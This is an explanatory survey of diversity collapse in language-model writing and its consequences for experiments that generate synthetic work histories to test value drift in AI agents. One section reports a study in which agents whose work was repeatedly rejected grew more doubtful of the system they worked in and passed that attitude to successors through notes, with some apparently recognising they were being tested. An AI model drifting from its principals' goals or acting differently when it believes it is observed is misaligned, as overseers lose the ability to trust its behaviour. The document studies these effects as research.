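# Diversity Collapse and Stylistic Homogeneity in Text Written by Language Models

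## What diversity collapse is and why it matters for experiments on value drift

Diversity collapse, also called mode collapse, is the concentration of a language model's outputs on a few of the many acceptable answers. A model asked a hundred times for a short story will write fluent stories, but often with far fewer than a hundred different plots. Someone who wants one story will hardly notice, but the repetition matters to anyone who needs many texts to represent the variety of the world. People now use language models to write such texts in bulk, including training data for other models, simulated customers, and invented pasts for AI agents (systems that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as email and a calendar).

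To find out whether months of work change an agent's values, a researcher can have a language model invent a record of that work, give the record to the agent, and then test the agent's values. This record is a synthetic history, and the model that writes it, together with its prompt and settings, is the generator. If the generator keeps returning to one plot, the researcher learns how the agent responds to that plot, but perhaps little about how it would respond to six months in a real office.

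### How a language model writes

Developers train a language model to predict text. Given the words "The meeting was", the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, perhaps 30 per cent for "moved", 20 per cent for "cancelled" and a tiny fraction for "haunted". Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The same request can therefore yield different texts, which vary more when the model spreads its probabilities more widely. The person running the model can adjust this spread with a setting called temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the likeliest tokens, so the software picks "moved" almost every time, while a high temperature evens out the probabilities, so "haunted" comes up more often.

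A model that has had only this training is a base model. It will continue any text, but it is awkward to use because it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore post-train it on examples of good answers, then usually on pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred, or with rewards for answers that score well. The familiar chat assistants are post-trained models.

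Comparing the outputs requires a measure of similarity. Counting shared words works poorly because two texts can have similar meanings and no words in common, as with "The client was furious" and "Our customer lost his temper". Researchers instead use embeddings. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that you can picture as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang et al., 2023) measures how varied a body of text is in meaning by averaging the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) over all pairs.

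### Diversity collapse and model collapse

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, applied the same kind of measure to Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. They sampled sixteen answers to each prompt across fifteen tasks. The average distance between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in two fully post-trained versions. They also computed an effective number, which is how many equally common kinds of answer would give the same diversity as the observed mix. It fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

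Some of that loss is welcome, because a base model's variety includes many mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of errors from the loss of variety among correct answers. When they counted only correct answers, 83 per cent of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following formatting instructions, and 38 per cent remained on a set of programming problems. This is why the definition refers to acceptable answers. Nearly any plausible account of somebody's working week is acceptable, so removing errors does little to justify a narrow range of accounts.

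Diversity collapse is easily confused with model collapse, which is the loss of rare content over successive generations of models, each trained on text that earlier models wrote. Guo and colleagues tested this by training a small model on human text, having it write a new dataset of the same size, and training a fresh copy of the original model on that dataset. They repeated the process for six generations, using news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. Diversity fell from generation to generation, most of all in tasks that called for creativity. This happens because a model seldom produces rare content, so the next model sees less of it in training and produces even less. The usual remedy, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is to keep real human text in the training data.

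Researchers dispute how severe model collapse would be in practice. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses in which the damage depends on strong assumptions and may be milder under realistic training. Guo and colleagues' chain was a harsh test because each model after the first learned only from the previous model's output.

Diversity collapse doesn't require such a chain. A single trained model already shows it, and someone who only prompts that model can't fix it by adding human text to the training data, because training is over. A loop resembling model collapse can also occur without retraining, when a model reads its own earlier output before writing more. For example, it may write March of a history after reading its own January and February. *Markovian Generation Chains* treats this kind of loop separately from model collapse and finds nothing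 in it that prevents sentence diversity from rising. Experimenters therefore have to measure whether a long history becomes less diverse as it goes on.

### Ten diaries, one story

Suppose a model writes diary entries for ten different people. In every entry, the writer wakes up uneasy, has a small disagreement with a colleague, goes for a walk, realises that the colleague was frightened, and resolves to be more patient tomorrow. The entries still have a rich vocabulary, varied sentences and details specific to each writer. The nurse notices the hum of the corridor lights, the baker has flour in the creases of his hands, and the surveyor complains about theodolites.

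Each entry has high within-text variety, meaning that its words and structures vary. The ten together have low between-text variety, because nearly the same things happen in each. A reviewer who reads one entry closely will approve it, and it will also pass an automated check that counts distinct words one entry at a time. Someone has to compare the entries to notice the repetition.

Karouzos and colleagues found something close to this when they prompted Olmo 3 to write stories. The version that reasons at length before it answers scored 0.80 for variety of wording, compared with 0.23 for the base model, but the average distance in meaning between its stories was only 0.20, compared with 0.54. The effective number of different stories among the sixteen dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6. A model acting as judge preferred these stories to the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons,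 which helps to explain why a person picking a generator by the quality of its samples could end up with one whose samples differ little in meaning.

The match with the diaries is not exact, because Karouzos and colleagues compared wording with meaning across answers to one prompt, not variety inside documents with variety between them. A further test used a classifier to check whether pairs of stories contradict each other, and by that measure the stories were still logically distinct. Texts can have similar embeddings but describe different events, so high embedding similarity is a reason to read the texts but doesn't prove that they share a plot.

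### Why researchers write histories for agents

Many agents now retain experience from one task to the next. Spencer (2026) points out in *Ground Truth First* that an assistant that drafts email or manages a project builds up months of interaction with one user. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three places where an agent can store experience: the current conversation, notes that persist after it, and the model's weights. They argue that a test at release captures one moment of a system that keeps changing. They propose putting the agent through long stretches of controlled interaction with scripted or simulated users, and pausing its learning at intervals to test it.

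Doing this with real experience is slow, since six months of office work take six months to collect, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Collecting other people's records is no easier, because office correspondence contains salaries, illnesses and clients' names. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of agents' long-term memory, avoided private user data by generating all of its interactions with language models. Synthetic histories also allow controlled comparisons that are impossible in a real office, because the experimenter can put a quarrel into one copy of a history and leave it out of another.

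The existing methods mostly outline a life first and then fill in the detail. For *DolphinBench*, a benchmark from the memory-software company Mem0, Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026) had a model describe three workers, then expand several years of each one's life into quarterly plans, weekly events and finally messages. Each history holds between 3,400 and 5,128 user messages and no replies, because every agent would reply differently. Spencer used a program to draw up a dated timeline of facts before a model wrote any text, so that the right answer to every later question was known in advance. In *MemoryForge*, Tang and Guo (2026) worked backward from a short description of a person. Their system picks the landmark events without which that person could not plausibly have turned out that way, then fills in a life around them.

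None of these three projects set out to study values. A history can test whether an agent remembers which café its user likes as long as it contains the café, even if the history isn't typical. In an experiment on value drift, however, the pattern of experience is the treatment, so an unrepresentative pattern is a different treatment. Rathi and colleagues acknowledge that their histories may lack the variety of writing styles and interactions in real conversations. Tang and Guo's planning suits role-play, where the aim is a coherent character. In a drift experiment, the same planning could bias the result because so many events in the history would lead towards one kind of person.

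### Value drift, apparent drift and two errors

Value drift is a lasting change, caused by experience, in what an agent prefers or how it weighs considerations. Apparent drift is any measured change in its answers or behaviour, whatever the cause. Experiments observe apparent drift, and researchers then have to argue that it reflects value drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) defines a related term, goal drift, as the tendency of agents to deviate from an original objective. An agent can lose track of an assigned task without any change in what it values.

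*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* shows the gap between apparent drift and value drift. In 3,680 sessions with models from three companies, each agent summarised a technical document. For half of the agents, a manager rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without saying what was wrong. These agents then expressed more doubt about the legitimacy of the system they worked in, by roughly 2 to 5 per cent on a seven-point scale. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for their successors. Successors who read notes from agents whose work had been repeatedly rejected showed the same shift, even though their own work was light.

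The answers changed, and the change lasted beyond the session, but it is much less clear whether any value changed. The experimenters suggest that the models may have been playing the role of a worker with a bad boss, which is common in their training text. A note can carry a role into a later session as easily as it carries a conviction. The experimenters also saw signs that some agents recognised the situation as a study.

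*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that, compared with a baseline of neutral memories, stored text can change how agents behave, including the settings they pass to their tools. A narrow synthetic history can therefore mislead researchers in two directions.

One error is false drift, in which the history produces a change that real experience would not. If the user in every generated quarrel blames the agent, turns out to be wrong, and apologises, then after dozens of these quarrels the agent may defer less to its users. Real users mostly drop the subject, or were right in the first place. The change would be a genuine response to the text, but it would be wrong to conclude that office work causes it.

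The opposite error is hidden drift, where the history lacks whatever would have produced a real change. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* gives a reason to expect it. A developer may be able to generate a synthetic memory as large as a real one and still fail to reproduce the long causal chain behind a real one, in which earlier memories influence which later ones survive. For example, a rebuff in February leads the agent to write a cautious note, the note changes how it handles a request in April, and by June it has a habit. A generator that writes each month as a self-contained episode omits these causal links. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, similarly criticize earlier research on drift and model preferences for relying on static, synthetic settings that lack the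 complexity of real environments.

Generating more histories of the same kind fixes neither error. Two hundred near-copies give a more precise estimate of the response to one story, which can make a wrong conclusion look secure. But the claim that narrowness causes either error is still an inference. The overwork experiment varied the working conditions, and Karouzos and colleagues varied the model, but neither varied the diversity of a history and then measured an agent's values.

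### An invented example: the office assistant

Suppose a laboratory has an agent that handles email, calendars and documents for a small team. The laboratory wants to know whether repeated conflict with users changes the agent's values, for instance whether it becomes less candid with people who have shouted at it. The laboratory decides to generate 200 histories, each covering six months. At ten user messages per working day, each history contains about 1,300 messages, and the whole set contains about 260,000. Nobody will read them all, so the laboratory will have to judge most of the corpus by measurement and the rest by sampling.

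The job runs roughly as follows. The laboratory defines conflict, decides how often it should occur, and finds human text to use as a baseline for judging whether a corpus is narrow. It chooses a model and a temperature, writes character descriptions and prompts meant to make the histories differ, and plans the events before generating any prose. It then produces a small batch, measures the variety within and between the histories, and revises the generator until the batch is good enough. Next, it generates the full set, along with neutral histories that match in length and style but lack the conflict. It gives both kinds to copies of the agent under test, compares what the copies say and do, and works out how much of any difference is value drift.

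## Comparing vocabulary, grammar and phrasing with human writing

When people and language models do the same writing task, a single model text often has a more varied vocabulary than a single human text. However, a large collection of model texts usually contains fewer distinct words than a human collection of the same size, and more repeated phrases and sentence patterns. The ten invented diaries also varied a lot within each text but little from one to the next.

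### Vocabulary in a single essay

Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, asked 240 people to write at least 250 words on whether broad knowledge is better than specialised knowledge, a question from an English-language exam. They gave the same question 30 times to each of four ChatGPT models (3.5, 4.0, o4-mini and 4.5). They then moved a 50-word window along every essay and counted the distinct words in each window, treating "walk" and "walked" as one word. The average count, a form of the moving-average type-token ratio, was 42.99 for the models and 38.49 for the people.

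The people also repeated words closer together. Their essays scored 16.39 for repetitions within 20 words, while the models' essays scored 6.87. Someone writing quickly might put "The client rang about the invoice, so I told the client the invoice was wrong." In a version with fewer close repetitions, the second "client" would be "customer" and the second "invoice" would be "bill". Real office messages probably contain many sentences like the first, so a synthetic history without them may be too polished.

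Length explains little of the gap. The model essays averaged 466 words and the human essays 273, but measuring variety within a fixed window of words largely removes the effect of length. GPT-4.5's essays were the shortest of the model essays, at about 350 words, yet they had more variety than GPT-4.0's, which averaged 543. Kendro and colleagues also trained a classifier without the two scores that depend on length. Using the other four, it correctly identified 70 of 72 test essays as human or model.

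The writers' backgrounds don't explain it either. Half of the writers had English as a first language, and education across the whole sample ranged from high school to a doctorate, with 30 people in each of eight groups. The groups did not differ reliably on any of the six measures, and a classifier did no better than chance at telling first-language writers from the rest. But all the participants answered one easy question for a flat fee, so some may have hurried, and people with more time might repeat themselves less.

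*Human vs. LLM Creativity* reports an even larger gap on a different score, which reflects how long a text runs before repetition lowers its variety below a fixed level. In the study's largest group of texts, the models averaged 190.83 and people writing without AI assistance averaged 97.22. Texts that people wrote with AI assistance averaged 99.10.

The window scores of Kendro and colleagues' essays also hint at sameness, because they varied less within each model (standard deviations of 0.57 to 0.81) than within each human group (1.57 to 2.09). Some people repeated themselves a great deal and others hardly at all, while any one model's essays all had roughly the same amount of variety. Scores for single essays can't be used to tell whether those essays used the same words.

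### Vocabulary across a whole corpus

Suppose a hundred essays each contain 250 distinct words. The corpus has a vocabulary of 250 words if every essay uses the same ones, and 25,000 if no two essays share a word. Each essay could get the same lexical diversity score in both cases.

Heaps' law describes how this combined vocabulary grows:

V(n) = K × n^β

Here V(n) is the number of distinct words in a corpus of n words, and K and β are numbers fitted to the data. The exponent β is normally below 1 because new text mostly reuses words that have already appeared. If β is 0.6, doubling the corpus increases its vocabulary by about half. A lower β means that the vocabulary grows more slowly as the corpus gets longer.

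Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fitted this curve to a public set of human answers to about 15,000 questions, and to twelve models' answers to the same questions. β was 0.618 for the human answers and ranged from 0.531 to 0.576 for the models. At a million tokens, the fitted values imply about 64,000 distinct words in the human answers and 46,000 in GPT-4o's. But K was lower for the human answers, so the fitted curves cross, and GPT-4o has the larger vocabulary up to roughly 5,000 tokens. Such fits are unreliable for very short texts, but the crossing is consistent with what Kendro and colleagues found in single essays.

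Answer length probably inflates this result. The human answers averaged 78.5 tokens and the models' 243, so a million human tokens cover about three times as many questions as a million model tokens. More questions cover more topics, which bring in more distinct words. A fairer test would hold the number of questions and the number of words equal.

Schaffelder and Gatt also report a lexical diversity score based on overlapping sequences of one to three words. The human answers scored 89.15 and the synthetic ones 79.60, and all twelve models scored below the people. It is unclear whether the score measures variety between texts or within them. The main text describes comparing each answer with the rest of the corpus, but an appendix labels the same 89.15 as diversity within individual responses. If the appendix is right, the score appears to contradict Kendro and colleagues. Length could account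 for much of the contradiction, since a 243-token answer has more room for repetition than a 78-token one, and this score has no fixed window to correct for that.

Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) provide better evidence on variety between texts in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*. They gave six models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 10,000 examples of each of five tasks, and measured variety across the outputs. For vocabulary, they drew 40,000 word sequences at random from each source to reduce the effect of output length. The gap between models and human writers was widest when the models continued stories from prompts that Reddit users had posted. On that task, every model produced less varied text than the human writers in vocabulary, grammar and meaning.

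Variety within a text and variety between texts can therefore move in opposite directions. A model can avoid repeating a word within one essay and still use much the same words in the next. The evidence fits this account well, although no study here measured both kinds of variety on the same texts with length held equal.

### Repeated phrases

The difference is easier to see in phrases than in single words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared two collections of eight million words each, one written by people and one by various models. The human collection had 122,758 distinct words and the model collection had 46,260. The number of distinct four-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences was 0.887 for the human text and 0.688 for the model text. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 870 times in the human text and 2,787 times in the model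 text.

For a smaller comparison in the same work, Massaro set a 2022 book of ChatGPT output, presented as the model's memoir, beside an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American memoir first published in the early twentieth century. The ChatGPT book contains "as an AI" 110 times, "I began to" more than 50 times and "despite these challenges" 16 times. Adams almost never repeats a four-word sequence, and his most frequent three-word sequence, "he could not", occurs 22 times.

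These texts are only loosely matched. Adams was an exceptional writer, and the ChatGPT book is from 2022. The two large collections were not answers to the same prompts, so differences in subject may account for some of the gap. Misspellings and other one-off words are a less likely explanation, because the pattern remained when Massaro removed words that occurred only once.

### Repeated sentence patterns

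Two sentences can share a structure but almost no words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for shared structures by replacing every word with its part of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both become article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. A part-of-speech sequence that recurs often across a corpus is a syntactic template.

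Shaib and colleagues had nine models summarise film reviews and searched for templates six words long. On average, 95 per cent of the model summaries contained at least one, compared with 38 per cent of the human texts. For news, the figures were about 90 per cent and 36 per cent.

A longer text has more chances to contain a template, so they also divided the number of templates by the number of words. For films, this nearly closed the gap for some models. Human summaries scored 0.040 and GPT-4o's scored 0.041, though Llama-3-70B's still scored 0.151. For news, the gap remained, with human writing scoring 0.013 and the models scoring between 0.024 and 0.042. The share of texts with a template, reported alone, may therefore reflect differences in length.

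In some genres, human writing is just as formulaic as model writing. In systematic reviews of medical evidence, 83 per cent of the human texts and 88 per cent of the model texts contained a template, and seven of the nine models used fewer templates per word than the human reviewers. People also write stock phrases such as "please find attached" and "let me know if you have any questions", so a synthetic email in an office history can be full of them and still be realistic.

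Model-written text can also lack patterns that people use. In their benchmark, Guo and colleagues tested for this in stories by comparing diagrams of how the words in each sentence depend on one another. More than 99 per cent of the models' sentence structures were close to something a person had written, but only 35 per cent of the human structures were close to anything from Llama-3.1. For Qwen2.5, which had the widest coverage, the figure was 75 per cent. "The old woman down the street" has a structure typical of the human stories, while the models overused the structure of "its feathers stained with blood".

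Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, looked for the same loss in unusual sentences. They had models continue Wikipedia articles from the first 256 words and news stories from the first 180, and answer questions from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. They then compared the originals with the new versions on reading level and four measures of sentence structure. Llama's results varied less than the human ones in 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and source. The exception was how deeply sentence parts were nested in the forum answers, which varied about as much in both.

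In the human text, reading level and two of the structural measures had a long tail of a few very high values. Llama's versions had a shorter tail in all three sources. They contained fewer sentences like "That she never replied to any of us worried him", in which a clause comes before the main verb. Average sentence length was similar in the human and model versions, so shorter sentences alone don't explain the difference.

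The averages also changed. Llama's encyclopedia articles were mostly more complex than the originals, and its forum answers were mostly as simple or simpler. Ju and colleagues conclude that the models distinguish between kinds of writing but exaggerate the differences. A generator asked for casual office chat could also exaggerate and make every message breezy. Ju and colleagues also noticed more closing sentences that sum up the article, including one that calls the letter A "important and versatile".

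### A model as an average author

*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) suggests why individual model texts can look normal. It compares opening paragraphs that the New York Times published between October 2023 and January 2024 with versions that six models wrote from the headline and first three words. All six models were released before the articles were published. The researchers analysed both sets with a detailed grammar of English that linguists have developed by hand over decades and that distinguishes about 300 ways of building a phrase.

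They then profiled twelve reporters with more than 100 sentences each, listing how often each reporter used every construction and type of word. Two reporters' profiles usually differed more from each other than either did from a model's. The models' profiles were all very similar to one another. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that a model's text is a kind of average of many people's grammatical habits. An average can be closer to two people than they are to each other, just as 15 is closer to both 10 and 20 than 10 is to 20.

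Each reporter's profile was based on less text than each model's, which makes it noisier, but the researchers got similar results when they cut the model samples to a comparable size. Subject matter is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a reporter may cover one field while each model wrote about everything in the newspaper. Trott also argues in *Language models and language change* that a corpus by many people comes from many writing processes, so a single model may look narrow beside it without being narrower than any one person.

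For a corpus of histories, the relevant comparison is with many people. If 200 histories are supposed to represent 200 different users, then 200 versions of an average user are a poor substitute, even if each is believable.

The average model text also has a recognisable style. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) had models continue human passages and compared the results with human writing on 66 features of grammar and rhetoric. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises their figures. Post-trained models used present participle clauses ("smiling, she closed the file") two to five times as often as people, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "implementation", 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people. According to the abstract of *Do LLMs write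 like humans?*, the differences persist in larger models and are greater after post-training.

However, no single construction reliably identifies model-written text. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' news sample, people used 1,736 participial clauses in 25,000 sentences, while the models averaged 1,116. This difference may be due to the genre or to the choice of models, since the original Llama models in that study were base models.

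Having a model rewrite human text, as a laboratory might do to disguise the people in real emails, doesn't avoid the problem. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), even when models made only minimal edits to human essays, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent. People who revised essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that human texts kept their meaning but became more uniform when different models polished or rephrased them. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Sourati and colleagues have since extended this work to more than 880,000 texts, with the same overall result.

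### Where models match or exceed people

Several comparisons show that model text is as diverse as human writing, or more so. When Guo and colleagues had models write the next line of a dialogue, the models' lines were more varied in vocabulary and meaning than the human ones. The human dialogues were scripts for people learning English, so they kept to simple words and everyday topics, and a baseline that narrow can make almost any model look diverse.

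The news study found a similar reversal that is harder to dismiss. Zamaraeva and colleagues scored how evenly each source spread its usage over the available options. On constructions, the people scored 3.342 and the models between 3.221 and 3.284. On grammatical types of word, such as nouns that can take a clause after them, five of the six models scored higher than the people. The people used about twice as many different words as any single model, but the six models together had a larger vocabulary than the people. Combining the models did not similarly widen their range of constructions, because they all relied on the same common ones.

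Differences in meaning can also be slight. In Schaffelder and Gatt's data, the average distance between sentences was 0.971 for people and 0.951 for models, perhaps because both were answering the same factual questions. Trott found that GPT-4's chat messages in a Turing test, when it used its best prompt, were statistically indistinguishable from people's in how predictable their words were on average. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a statistical model that used linguistic features to separate human from machine-influenced writing scored only 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

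Most of these figures describe models released between 2022 and 2025. Newer models don't necessarily write more like people. In the essays Kendro and colleagues studied, the two newest models were the furthest from the human scores. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (November 2026) found that reviews by six models still formed separate clusters by style, and that some models varied their style more than others. These results don't give a reliable number for a generator chosen today, so the laboratory has to measure its own.

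### What to check first

The first step is to find phrases that recur across histories by counting how many of the 200 histories contain each four-word sequence, then reading the hundred that appear in the most histories. The number of histories is more useful than the total number of uses. If one invented user writes "quick question for you" 50 times, that may be a believable habit, but if 150 users write it, the habit comes from the generator.

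The next step is to make the same list from human office messages, using the same number of writers and the same amount of text for each. Removing signatures, quoted replies and automatic notices from both sets first keeps them from filling the top of the list. Comparing two halves of the human messages with each other shows how much difference is normal. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) similarly scales the gap between model and human text by the ordinary variation between consecutive passages of human text.

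If the phrases look acceptable, repeating the count with parts of speech in place of words will catch a generator that fills the same sentence with different nouns. The next step is to compare the shortest, plainest and most tangled messages in the synthetic set with those in the human set, because a corpus can have the right averages and still lack one-word replies such as "ok" or simple requests that take four clauses.

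## Comparing sentiment, events and repetition in synthetic and real histories

Counting phrases reveals repeated wording, but a synthetic history with varied wording can still contain moods and events unlike those of a real life. To look for such differences, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) collected three weeks of messages between real people for *REALTALK* and compared them with LoCoMo, a set of long model-written dialogues published in 2024.

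### Three weeks of real messages

Ten Americans aged 18 to 25 each messaged two partners for 16 to 21 days, which produced ten conversations. The conversations averaged about 17,100 tokens, compared with 13,400 in LoCoMo. Three of the five researchers had also worked on LoCoMo, and they designed the new collection to parallel it.

They used trained classifiers to label each message as positive, negative or neutral, and to assign it one of 11 emotions such as anger, fear or joy. They then measured the variety of each person's moods as entropy:

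H = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the person's messages that have label x. Someone whose messages are all positive scores 0 bits. With 80 per cent positive, 10 per cent neutral and 10 per cent negative, the score is 0.92, and an even split across the three labels gives the maximum of 1.58. With 11 emotion labels, the maximum is 3.46. Raising 2 to the power H converts the score into an effective number of moods.

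The real speakers' scores ranged from 0.52 to 1.56 bits for sentiment and from 1.04 to 2.74 bits for emotion. The lowest emotion score is equivalent to using about two emotions equally often, and the highest to using nearly seven. Lee and colleagues found more varied sentiment and emotion in the real messages than in LoCoMo, and larger differences between speakers. They plot LoCoMo's scores but don't list them, so the size of the gap is less clear than its direction.

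The detailed scores also show how varied real people can be. Participants talked only within three separate groups, one of four people and two of three. In the published scores, which cover eight of the ten conversations, nobody in the group of four scored above 1.53 bits for emotion, and nobody in the other two groups scored below 2.08. A narrow range of moods is therefore quite believable in one user, but more suspicious if all 200 users in a corpus share it.

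A language model scored each message's empathy out of 6, giving up to two points each for expressing concern, showing understanding, and asking about the other person's feelings. Real speakers' averages ranged from 0.87 to 3.53. LoCoMo's characters scored higher and differed less from one another. If someone complains that their train was late again, a real friend might reply "ugh, same", while a simulated friend is more likely to sympathise at length and ask how they are coping.

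The finding on intimacy is weaker. Lee and colleagues conclude that real conversations gradually become more intimate, while simulated ones start out intimate. But of the 16 trend-line slopes they published for individual speakers, ten were negative, one was zero and only five were positive. Four of those five came from two conversations that shared a participant. A generator therefore shouldn't have to make every working relationship grow warmer.

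Lee and colleagues also write that pairs revisited topics six to eight times. Their table gives the same numbers under the heading "Topics", so these may instead be the number of topics each pair covered. They give no equivalent for LoCoMo, so the comparison can't show whether real pairs return to a subject more often than simulated ones.

The timing of the messages is easier to interpret. Half the replies came within about two minutes, but the average was 21 minutes and the longest gap was nearly 28 hours. People often sent several messages in a row, up to 68. They also made typos and used abbreviations such as "dunno".

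*REALTALK* is more useful for its methods and the direction of the differences than for its exact numbers, which should not become targets for an office history. Eight of the participants were students and two were veterinary technicians. The researchers paid them and asked for at least 50 messages a day, which ruled out quiet days. They also suggested subjects such as family and pop culture, and allowed participants to make things up. The classifiers were trained on tweets, and the only synthetic text came from one dataset generated by older models.

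### Polite, active and similar users

More recent studies have compared real and simulated users of AI agents, online shops and other services. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2 per cent of simulated users' turns contained a marker of politeness such as "please" or an apology, compared with 19.9 per cent of real users' turns. Simulated users also asked questions about twice as often. The conversations had similar numbers of turns and words per turn, so comparing message lengths would not have revealed these differences.

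*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) similarly found that simulated customers were wordier, more uniformly polite and less accusatory than real ones. The simulated customers also supplied more of the details an agent needs, which made the agent's job easier. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that they missed some behaviours of real users and added some that real users did not show.

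In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used much longer records, three months of logs from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform. They had models predict what each user would do next. Real users took positive actions, such as liking a video or buying a product, on fewer than 10 per cent of occasions. The models overestimated this engagement by 40 to 60 per cent. In customer-service conversations, real users were often strongly negative, while the models' messages were mostly neutral or positive.

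The simulated users were also too similar to one another. Chen and colleagues calculated the ratio of how much each user's behaviour varied over time to how much users differed from one another. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users, so individuals were easy to tell apart. It was between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated users, so two users differed only slightly more than one user did from one occasion to another.

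Some of the positive tone comes from the generators' instructions. The generation prompt for *DyadMem*, the memory test mentioned earlier, specifies "healthy, positive" plots and limits dramatic tension to ordinary friction such as scheduling or budgets. Those rules suit a public dataset. But the laboratory in the office example wants to study agents whose users have shouted at them, and similar rules could remove most of those incidents from the histories it generates.

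However, real users are not always more varied than synthetic ones. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) extracted personal traits and preferences from conversations and measured the average embedding distance between users. Real users of a public chatbot scored 0.656, while three synthetic datasets scored 0.649, 0.689 and 0.706. Many of the real users talked only about coding. When the researchers filtered the real data and selected 5,000 users for diversity, the score rose to 0.737, higher than any of the synthetic datasets.

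### Similar plots

A history also needs a plot, and language models tend to give different stories similar plots. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 writing prompts from Reddit, each with several human-written stories of 200 to 300 words. They had ten models write stories from the same prompts. They repeatedly took one story as a reference and asked which of two others had the more similar plot. People judged 100 of these comparisons, and automatic methods judged the rest.

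When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the reference, it was usually closer to the reference in plot than the other candidate was. For most of the larger models, this happened 80 to 90 per cent of the time. When the reference and one candidate were both by human writers, the human candidate was closer only 30.8 per cent of the time, so a human story was usually closer in plot to a model's story than to another person's. One model story can therefore look typical of human writing even though a hundred model stories cover far fewer plots than a hundred human ones. The same seems to be true of grammar, where the models in the news study resembled average reporters.

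*Echoes in AI* (2025) found the same thing in individual plot elements, which recurred when a model continued a story several times and even when a different model continued it. Elements from human stories seldom reappeared. An earlier comparison of film synopses, *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), found that model plots were typically happier than human plots, reached their turning points earlier and contained fewer setbacks.

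These studies used fiction, but their findings may also apply to office histories, even though those aren't meant to be good stories. Many pipelines start by asking a model to outline a person's year, which is much like asking for a plot. If the outlines are similar, 200 histories may all include a difficult spring, a reconciliation in early summer and a promotion.

### The missing mundane repetition

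Such a corpus repeats the same events across different people but lacks the repetition found within one person's life. A real office worker might ask an assistant to move the same weekly meeting 15 times in six months, chase the same supplier every month, and complain about the same printer until somebody replaces it. Another worker's chores would be different but recur just as often. In a poor synthetic corpus, every worker might have the same crisis with a client in March, and none would ask for the same thing twice.

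People who build synthetic histories often remove mundane repetition on purpose. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*, built LifeMem, a year of invented conversations in one person's life. They started with a character and a social circle, then planned eleven storylines covering areas such as work, health and the household. A model combined these into a summary of the year and expanded it into months, weeks, days and then dialogue. After each stage, annotators corrected contradictions, such as a character being in two places at once, and pruned "repetitive or mundane event patterns".

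Pruning made sense because models that write directly about daily experience often produce vague, repetitive descriptions, as Zheng and colleagues note. Much of what the annotators cut was probably an artefact of the model. But the same instruction would also remove a weekly shopping trip, which is repetitive and mundane too. The number of events in LifeMem also stays stable from month to month. This keeps a memory test from favouring one season, but a real office is busier before a deadline and quieter during the holidays.

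For a companion dataset, Zheng and colleagues started from a week of real video recorded by six people. They tried to transcribe the audio but found the conversation too sparse and the recordings too noisy for usable transcripts. So they had a model write dialogue from summaries of each ten-minute segment. The resulting dataset keeps the real order of events but fills much of the silence with invented dialogue.

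Other projects do something similar. DyadMem's prompt sets off-topic chat at about 15 per cent but bans phrases such as "every week I" from it, because a habit mentioned there might count as a fact to remember. For *UTILMEM*, Qing, Shi and Vosoughi (2026) built each user's history from existing material such as Reddit posts and students' chats with an AI tutor. They chose sessions on different subtopics for breadth, which makes a user less likely to keep returning to one problem. They acknowledge that the models' rewriting may have introduced "stylistic regularities" and "templated structures".

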